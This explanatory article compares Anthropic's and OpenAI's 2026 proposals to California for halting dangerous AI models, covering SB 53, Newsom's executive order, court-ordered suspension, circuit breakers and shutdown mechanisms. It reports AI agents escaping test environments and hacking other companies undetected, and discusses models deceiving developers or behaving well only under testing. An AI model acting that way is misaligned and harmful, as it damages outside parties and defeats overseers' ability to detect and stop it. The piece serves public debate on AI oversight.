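# Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 proposals to California for stopping dangerous AI models

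## What California asked for and why

In October 2026, Anthropic proposed to California Governor Gavin Newsom that the state attorney general be able to ask a court to suspend a dangerous AI model's deployment, its developer's internal use of it, or its further development. Five days later, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

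The letters, dated 15 and 20 October, answered an executive order Newsom signed on 18 September, according to iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the two proposals. Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), drawing on Politico. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not propose giving any government the power to block a model.

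### What there is to switch off

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The company that trains the model, known as its developer, arrives at these numbers by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. The weights are stored in a file that engineers can copy like any other. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, lawmakers usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is a hundred million billion billion.

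The developer runs many copies of such a model by loading its weights onto chips in data centres, often on computers rented from another company. Each copy can handle requests from many users, and if one is switched off, new requests go to the others. Switching off every copy ends the service, but the developer still has the weights and can start the model again. A lasting halt therefore depends on who has the power to decide whether the model stays off, and on what they decide.

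An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps, while a plain chatbot only returns text. An operator can cut one agent off from its tools and leave every other copy of the model running, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing the model. But the agent may already have deleted files or copied passwords on other people's computers, and stopping it does not undo that.

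It also matters which activity a stop applies to. Under California law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access that serves mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Internal use is a developer's use of a model within the company, for example to write code or run research, and it includes models that are never released. An order against deployment alone would still allow internal use. In several of the incidents that alarmed California in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. It is not clear that a power to block public releases would have covered those incidents.

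The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run copies on their own machines. According to iXBT, OpenAI's letter noted that a developer cannot always disable such copies. The letter also objected to the popular term "kill switch" because no universal button exists and different emergencies might call for halting a training run, isolating an agent, withdrawing its access to tools or a network, or suspending a service. Newsom had acknowledged when he signed the order that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to," as The Tribune reported in *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

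### SB 53, the law already in force

California already had a law on frontier models when the two companies wrote their proposals. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Anthropic supported, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill also by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required a shutdown capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described the new bill's approach as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency.

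The act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

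A large frontier developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents, and manages the dangers of internal use, including the danger that a model evades the company's oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send a confidential summary of the risks from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its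 intended uses.

The act sets no safety standard for these frameworks, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own. So a company that failed to halt a model at a certain level of danger would break the law only if it had promised to halt it.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that what a developer does with a frontier model, from building and storing it to using and deploying it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

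- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers of either size must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to, tampering with, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The third is loss of control of a model that causes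 death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Except in cases of deception, a developer has to report an incident only if someone has suffered harm. If an agent escapes a test, breaks into another company's servers and does a few million dollars' worth of damage without injuring anyone, the developer must report it only if the episode fits the clause on deception. It may not fit, because an agent can break into another company's servers without deceiving its developer. Legislators narrowed several incident categories to cases of actual harm to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

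The penalties are small for companies of this size. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. That maximum, which legislators had cut from $10 million, is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company right at the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act also places duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under it for breaching those duties.

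Nothing in SB 53 lets the state stop a model. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but it cannot order the developer to do anything about the model. The act allows injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, and the attorney general has since turned to those remedies against OpenAI.

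### Executive Order N-9-26

Several incidents in 2026 strained this arrangement. In the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products. He also cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. His office singled out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). TheWrap reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in frontier development less than a week before Newsom signed the order, and that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed the call.

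Part of the order sped up work on two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September. SB 813 provides for the state to certify "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency, which would run both schemes, to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and to complete the groundwork for the registry by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires developers to use these organizations or auditors, as CalMatters noted.

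The rest of the order looked towards new legislation. Newsom gave the agency until 16 November to send him recommendations, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and with national experts, on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amending the state's AI safety laws. He asked it to consider at least these changes:

- requiring large frontier developers to embed verification organizations onsite in their labs, for periodic audits and evaluations;
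- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to take in a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported.

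Newsom's request for a kill switch did not define the switch or say who would operate it, and nothing on his list raised the possibility of the state itself forcing a developer to stop. OpenAI's proposal stays within his request, while Anthropic's covers that further possibility, which the words "at least" in the request left room for.

On 23 September the governor's office named four outside experts to advise the agency, in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Jason Goldman led product work at Google and Twitter early on and later became the first White House Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House Office of Science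 and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, is a former senior adviser to the United States AI Safety Institute. The group has more expertise in governance than in engineering, and the governor's office said it would also engage with technical researchers.

The order directs state agencies and imposed no new duty on any developer. Only the Legislature can turn the agencies' recommendations into law. The governor's office released the agency's report on 18 November with *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report went beyond the governor's list and recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. As Rob Wiblin observed in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, none of it was yet law in early December. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

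### Four questions for comparing ways to stop a model

Most of the important differences among proposals and actual attempts to stop AI models concern who decides to stop a model, on what evidence, how fast, and who reviews the decision.

Under SB 53, the developer decides whether to switch off a dangerous model. The developer knows the system best but loses the most money by switching it off. An official has no revenue at stake but depends on others for technical knowledge. A judge usually knows less about AI than either and can act only when somebody brings a case.

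The developer holds most of the evidence, including the activity logs, the test results and the model itself, while the state receives published frameworks and confidential summaries. Any rule must also set how much danger justifies stopping a model. If the state must wait for proof of harm, it will act too late to protect the first victims, but if it can act on a forecast, it will sometimes stop a model that would have hurt no one and interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it.

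How quickly an AI system can be stopped depends on the method. A developer can cut off a single agent soon after noticing a problem. A court order takes longer because someone must file a request and a judge must consider it, even for a temporary restraining order, the fastest form of injunction. Either method works only after someone notices the problem, which may take longer than the shutdown itself. Some of the hacking that Newsom cited in his order had gone undetected for months.

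Review can come before a stop, if a judge has to approve it, or afterwards, if the developer challenges the order. A decision to keep a model running may need review just as much. Under SB 53, nobody has the power to overrule a developer that keeps a dangerous model running, as long as the developer has followed its own framework.

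## Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered suspension

In its letter of 15 October, Anthropic proposed a way for a judge to overrule such a developer. Politico published the letter's contents on 27 October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine. The terms described here come from press accounts, which quote the letter in short fragments and at first disagreed about what Anthropic had said on kill switches.

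### From an evaluator's finding to a court order

The process would begin with an independent evaluator, an outside body that examines a developer's models and safety claims. An evaluator that found a risk could report it to California's attorney general. If the attorney general concluded that the company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, he or she would then ask a court for an order, Infobae reported. A judge could then suspend the models' deployment, their use inside the company, or further work on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, described the order as a pause, and iXBT called it temporary, but neither said how long it would last.

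Under Anthropic's proposal, neither the evaluator, the attorney general nor the judge can stop a model alone. The evaluator understands the model but can only report what it finds. The attorney general can bring a case but needs a judge to grant the order, and the judge can't act until there is a case. This makes a rash or politically motivated stop less likely, but each step adds some delay.

The order could ban a model's release and also suspend its internal use and development. This would let a judge act on a model that had misbehaved in testing, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

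Because a judge has no technical means of switching off a model, the developer's engineers would have to carry out the order. The proposal therefore works only if they can stop the model.

The attorney general would go to court only over a risk that is both catastrophic and imminent. This test is more demanding than the phrase "serious risk", which Anthropic's letter used to describe what a review might find, as quoted in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). If "catastrophic" has the meaning it has in SB 53, the damage already done by an agent that had broken into a few companies would not meet the test. The attorney general would have to argue from what the agent, or others like it, could do next.

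"Imminent" may be the harder word to interpret. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a half-trained model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer plans to release it in June with untested safeguards. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the harm is imminent in March. On a strict reading it is not, but that reading would make the power to suspend development of little use, because a model in training rarely poses an immediate threat. Anthropic presumably meant something looser, since it listed development among the things a court could suspend.

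### Evaluators' access, pay and selection

The procedure depends on what the evaluator can see. According to Infobae, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have access similar to what banks give their external auditors and to what the company's own risk staff have. The developer could withhold sensitive customer data and technical details unrelated to risk.

Anthropic had begun to try this on itself. On the date of the letter, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were beginning to receive much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can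 ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

Most evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, described three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see more than those at the bottom and can publish without permission. At the bottom, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results. Relying on such an evaluator for the first step would weaken a process that ends in court, because the company under review could keep the evaluator's findings from the public.

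Developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, and an evaluator that reports unfavourable findings may lose the work. Anthropic proposed that developers instead pay into a state-run fund, which would pay the evaluators. State authorities would also rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their reasoning and their record of detecting risks. The state could then require each developer to use at least one highly rated evaluator, or assign evaluators by lot or in rotation.

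If a developer can choose among the highly rated evaluators, it can still choose the most lenient one, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Assigning evaluators by lot or rotation removes that incentive. The ratings are also hard to establish, because a record of detecting risks takes years to build and depends partly on luck. An evaluator assigned to a careful developer, for example, may have few risks to detect.

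The letter's last supporting measure is a public risk report, which large developers would publish at least every six months. According to iXBT, it would cover models that a company uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than its public ones. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are confidential. Under Anthropic's proposal, the public would learn that a company had a much more capable model, and what dangers the company saw in it, before the company released it.

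### Circuit breakers

Under Anthropic's proposal, court orders are for extreme cases. For everyday problems, the company proposed a "circuit breaker", named after the device that cuts power only to the part of a house with a fault. Monitoring systems would detect a problem and respond at the level where it arose. iXBT listed four levels: a single agent, a customer, a deployment environment and the whole model.

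Anthropic wrote that fully withdrawing a model makes sense only in extreme situations, Infobae reported. Suppose an agent doing maintenance work for a customer starts probing an unrelated company's servers. The developer can stop that agent and leave the customer's other work running. If the customer is directing dozens of agents to do the same, stopping them one at a time is pointless, so the developer cuts off the customer's access. If the fault lies in one product, such as a coding tool that gives every agent more network access than it needs, the developer suspends that product. The developer needs to withdraw the model only if the behaviour comes from the model itself and appears wherever the model runs. Anthropic also wrote that it already had processes for critical incidents and rapid shutdown, which it updates as models become more capable.

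There is a good practical argument for having stops of different sizes, from a single agent to a whole model. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on is so disruptive that any company will hesitate and want strong evidence first. A developer can stop one agent on suspicion alone, or let software do it automatically, because doing so causes almost no disruption.

The weakness of this approach is that a developer may misdiagnose the problem. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a tendency that shows in one agent may be present in every other. A developer that treats each episode as a local fault could keep stopping agents one by one while the underlying problem continued in the rest. The approach also depends on monitoring to detect problems. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed ways to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control,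 and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down, among directions that needed "much more work across the field".

### What Anthropic said about kill switches

Reuters first reported that Anthropic opposed any requirement for developers to build kill switches that could shut down an entire model. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* still has that wording. In the revised story, Rozen wrote instead that Anthropic believed such requirements could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". Rozen's French version, *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, also has the softer wording. The note above it lists a quotation from Anthropic and a mention of OpenAI's letter as additions by Reuters, but does not mention a correction.

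Other accounts support the revised version. Infobae and Stanciuc both reported that Anthropic wanted every frontier developer to be able to shut down its models quickly, and Infobae specified that this included models in internal use. Both also reported that the warning was about a law that dealt only with shutdown. So the word "opposes" was wrong, or at least badly misleading, because Anthropic favoured the ability to shut a model down and objected to a law that required nothing more.

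The accounts don't make clear whether "should be able" means that the law should require every developer to be able to stop its models, or only that a responsible company would ensure it can. OpenAI is clearer because it proposes a legal duty.

The warning has some merit. A company could build an excellent shutdown mechanism, pass an annual test of it, and never use it, either because nobody noticed the danger or because executives disagreed about how bad it was. Lawmakers who had required the mechanism might believe they had dealt with the problem. Anthropic proposes monitoring to help detect dangers, and a role for the attorney general in case executives disagree about how serious they are.

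### The June framework and what the letter took from it

Most of the letter's ideas come from the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy document published in June and written mainly for the federal government. The framework recommends that governments have some way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It says there is much room for debate about how to do this and gives a range of options that policymakers could combine.

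The framework would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could cover a company that builds powerful models but sells little. SB 53 could miss such a company because its upper tier depends on revenue alone.

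Under one of the options for blocking models, a government agency would read developers' published documents and the evaluators' reports, and look for any of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified, or not sufficiently disinterested;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
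- the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards in place.

Only the last of these is a finding of danger. The others concern the quality of the evidence, so the agency could act against a developer that had made it impossible to tell whether its models were dangerous. The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already deployed.

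Anthropic then described ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing one itself. If catastrophe was imminent, lawmakers could let it impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, or could have its lawsuit heard ahead of other cases. Under what Anthropic called "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge a remedy through a faster form of judicial review.

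Of these options, the letter proposes the strictest form of judicial control, in which the government must persuade a court before any suspension takes effect. None of the accounts of the letter mentions a provisional remedy. The attorney general takes the place of the agency, which suits California because that office already enforces SB 53 and no agency there is responsible for supervising frontier developers.

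According to Infobae and Stanciuc, the letter would also let the state go to court only if a catastrophe is imminent, whereas in the framework imminence is a reason to let the government move faster than usual. Their accounts do not list the violations concerning missing documents and poor evaluations as grounds for suspension. In these respects, the state would have less power under the letter than under the fullest version of the framework.

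The letter's proposal is broader than the framework in one respect, because it expressly included further development. The framework's remedies concern the deployment, use and accessibility of models, and none of them halts training. They might extend to a model that only employees can reach, since Anthropic sometimes uses "deploy" for internal use as well.

Anthropic's position had changed considerably in two years. In its comments on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, Anthropic (2024) called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred "a vector for overreach". By July 2026, it was supporting language in a Massachusetts bill that would require leading developers to engage independent evaluators of catastrophic risk and have the attorney general enforce the requirement, as Terms.Law (2026) reported. Models had become far more capable in the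 meantime, and Anthropic, which had supported state transparency laws, argued in June that transparency alone was therefore no longer enough. That same month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, and later lifted the order. This may help explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved.

### The draft federal bill and Amodei's essay

Anthropic was making a similar case in Washington. Infobae, citing Politico, reported that the company had circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people, or causing $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc wrote that the Commerce Department would make the request to block a model.

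These figures are almost the same as California's, which SB 53 uses to define the risks a developer must assess and describe. A high threshold there mostly reduces paperwork, but in the draft bill it limits when the government may intervene. The power would not cover a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people or do $600 million in damage, so officials would have to rely on other laws.

The draft leaked and drew a backlash, which Stanciuc's article links to. Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine *National Review* that the regulatory proposals of Anthropic's chief executive had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Members of Congress had meanwhile considered more forceful designs. Rozen reported that in September a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill that would let the government block the release of models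 it deemed unsafe. The developer would then have to sue in federal court, with the model off the market in the meantime, whereas under the letter to Newsom the state would have to sue, and the model would keep running until a judge decided otherwise. A House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Neither bill had advanced by late October.

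On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He argued that self-regulation would not be enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The essay proposes five principles for a federal law, two of which would allow the government to stop a model.

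Under the first of these two proposals, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. The second would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels and left a qualified agency to set them.

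The capability rule would remove the difficulty with imminence. A regulator would only have to establish that a model had reached a given capability level without safeguards to match, not predict when it would hurt someone. This is much closer to how governments license aircraft and drugs, which Amodei used as comparisons. The rule would also depend heavily on measurements of capability and safety that are still crude, and on whoever chooses the levels.

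It is also unclear how far the courts would be involved. Diario TI reported that regulators would have the power to order the halt and did not mention a judge. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the authorities would have to follow a clearly defined procedure, which might or might not involve a judge. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described the halt as temporary.

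To support this power, the other principles would require developers to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei asked Congress to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, which would leave room for a California law along the lines of the October letter. Companies that complied would still be liable in civil court for harm caused by their carelessness.

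Anthropic had also voluntarily halted some development. It postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the improvements fell short. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Small-scale research continued. A court-ordered suspension of development might look similar, with the company postponing a large training run while continuing smaller experiments and safety work. The delay also shows that a frontier developer can survive such a pause, at least one that it chose and timed itself.

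Critics on the left and among AI safety researchers thought the essay was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reported safety experts' view that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed in a bill. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputed the premise that careful management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that premise is false, suspending models one at a time, based on evidence about each, would leave the larger danger in place. Amodei replies that a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built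 safely.

### Whether a court could act in time

A court order would come too late to stop an attack already under way. An AI agent can copy a password and use it within seconds. Even a temporary restraining order takes far longer, and Anthropic's design requires an evaluator and the attorney general to each reach a conclusion before anyone requests one. For such attacks, Anthropic proposes the circuit breaker, which the developer operates without asking anyone.

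The court is useful when a developer knows of a danger but continues anyway. The developer may think the evaluator is wrong, or fear falling behind a rival. Such disputes, training runs and release preparations all last for days or weeks, so a judge who took several days to rule could still prevent most of the harm. An embedded evaluator would also help, because it could warn the attorney general while the company was still arguing internally. It could later check that the company was obeying an order against internal use, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

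In an awkward case between these two, a model is doing serious damage over several days and its developer insists that the problem is under control. The provisional remedy in the June framework would suit this case well, because officials could stop the model at once and defend the decision in court afterwards. A fast-tracked lawsuit would suit it less well but would still be better than an ordinary one. Anthropic had both ideas available in October, and California would need to add at least one of them to the letter's design.

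Speed also depends on how much the judge has to learn. Few judges could assess a claim that a model had deceived its developer during testing, and the developer would bring its own experts, who know the model better than anyone. The attorney general's case would rest largely on the evaluator's report. A well-reasoned report from an evaluator with a good record might persuade a judge in an afternoon, but resolving a disagreement between two qualified evaluators could take weeks.

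### The shortage of evaluators

Anthropic conceded in the June framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Its arrangement with METR, which gives six researchers the same access as employees, shows how limited independent evaluation still is. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. The six researchers also receive as many documents as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it without reservation.

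A state scheme would need many such teams. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed a White House agreement that provides for independent evaluation. If only one or two organisations can do the work at the depth Anthropic describes, choosing between them by lot would make little difference, and rotation would mean the same people evaluating one rival after another. Funding may be a smaller problem than staffing. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few people understand frontier models well enough to dispute their developers' claims, and the developers are trying to hire them too.

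Deep access also makes evaluators more attractive to attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believed that they had reached nothing sensitive. Attackers would have reason to try much harder against an evaluator with access to several frontier developers at once, so Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect themselves in proportion to their access.

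Anthropic proposes to start before there are enough qualified evaluators. The framework would require each developer to engage at least one regularly, beginning within six months of the law's enactment, while the government set standards, explored licensing and helped to fund new organisations. A government body might eventually take over some or all of the evaluation. Anthropic also suggested that lawmakers could begin with lighter enforcement and strengthen it as evaluators matured. This is a reasonable way to build an institution, but the power to stop a model would be least reliable in its first years, when models are improving quickly.

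### When the evaluator sees nothing

Accounts of the letter describe the attorney general going to court on the basis of an evaluator's finding. Without one, the attorney general has no obvious way to begin, even if newspapers are reporting that the model has attacked a hospital. An evaluator may miss a danger because it is testing for something else, because the company withheld the relevant logs, or because the model behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

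The June framework covers part of this gap. An agency could act if an evaluator had too little time or access, without having to show that the model was dangerous. A developer that hid its logs could therefore be banned from further deployments. But if the evaluator had full access and overlooked the problem, there would be no violation, and the rule on cabined discretion would forbid the agency to substitute its own judgement. Anthropic accepted that risk to prevent officials from stopping models on a hunch or out of hostility to a company.

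Under the framework, employees and contractors could also report safety concerns to the government without fear of retaliation, and developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, so staff would have someone outside the company's hierarchy to tell about their concerns. Such a tip could lead an evaluator to look again. It would help more if the attorney general could act on it directly or order a new evaluation at short notice, but neither power appears in the accounts of the letter.

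Conversely, the attorney general might do nothing after an evaluator reports a grave danger, and nobody could compel a lawsuit. An evaluator that can publish without permission could at least make the inaction public, which is a strong reason to insist on METR's terms for any evaluator whose findings might lead to a suspension. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted by iXBT, argued that independent oversight should examine a developer's failures to act as well as the measures it takes. The same scrutiny would have to extend to the attorney general, the only official who could bring the case under Anthropic's proposal.

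## OpenAI's proposal for mandatory shutdown mechanisms

OpenAI's letter of 20 October proposes legally requiring companies to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms, while leaving the decision to stop a model with the companies that run it. As with Anthropic's letter, this description relies on press accounts, of which iXBT's is the most complete.

### Four kinds of stop

OpenAI prefers the term "emergency shutdown mechanisms" to "kill switch" because an operator may need any of four kinds of shutdown, each of which leaves something else running.

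Halting a training run stops a model from becoming more capable. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer's software regularly saves the model's weights in files called checkpoints, so engineers can stop the run and resume it later with little work lost. In the later stages of training, a model often practises with tools such as a command line, so a halt can also interrupt harmful actions. It does not affect earlier versions of the model that people are already using.

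Isolating an agent means cutting it off from networks and other agents while keeping its memory and activity logs. This suits an operator who suspects a problem but doesn't yet understand it, because deleting the agent could destroy the evidence. It works less well if the agent has started other agents elsewhere, since the operator has to find those before isolating them.

An agent reaches its tools through passwords and digital keys issued to it. If the operator revokes them, the agent can no longer send email, make payments or change code, but the model behind it can still answer questions. The operator can revoke only the access it knows about. An agent that has stolen another company's password can keep using it until that company changes it or the operator cuts the agent's network connection.

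Suspending a service has the widest effect on the public. Every customer loses access to the model through the product at once, including those who depend on it for urgent work. The developer's own staff may still be able to use the model.

Anthropic's circuit breaker covers a similar range of levels, from a single agent to a whole model in use, but OpenAI's list also includes a model still in training.

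If a statute left "kill switch" undefined, as Newsom's order did, a control that takes a chatbot offline might satisfy it, even though that control would not stop an agent loose in a testing environment. Naming separate mechanisms lets lawmakers set a test for each, such as how long engineers take to halt a training run or how quickly they can cancel all of an agent's keys.

Flexible wording also lets a developer do too little. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and the developer only removes one of the agent's tools, the developer can say that it used an emergency shutdown mechanism. It is unclear from the press accounts who would have to judge whether it used the right one.

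### The duty to use them

A law that only required developers to build shutdown mechanisms would risk creating the false reassurance that Anthropic warned about. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this by also requiring developers to use them. However, iXBT describes the trigger for this duty only as the appearance of a threat, and none of the press accounts names an official who would enforce it. The letter itself may be more precise on both points.

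OpenAI's own incident rules suggest a shutdown trigger between proven harm and mere suspicion. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's responders pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A statute could similarly require a company to stop an activity unless it can show by a set deadline that the alert is false, and an auditor could check the logs to see whether the company had complied.

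OpenAI has been vaguer about bigger decisions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". OpenAI itself would judge which risks were unacceptable and which safeguards were sufficient.

According to Lehane, OpenAI's preparedness framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, already requires the company to stop in those circumstances. That promise has some legal force because SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. OpenAI is therefore largely asking California to write into law something it has already promised. The proposed law would also bind rivals that have promised less, and no company could escape the duty by revising its framework.

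If legislators added the duty to SB 53, the attorney general, who already enforces the act, would naturally enforce it. If they chose only a fine as the remedy, the state could punish a developer for refusing but could not stop the model. If they also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a judge could order the developer to carry out its duty, which would be close to Anthropic's court-ordered suspension. How much the two companies' proposals differ therefore depends heavily on the remedy, which OpenAI, judging by press accounts, did not specify.

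OpenAI did not ask for such a power, according to Politico's account as relayed by Stanciuc and Infobae, but neither reported that the company had argued against it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would combine the two measures by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and requiring companies to create the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

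### Dividing the duty among companies

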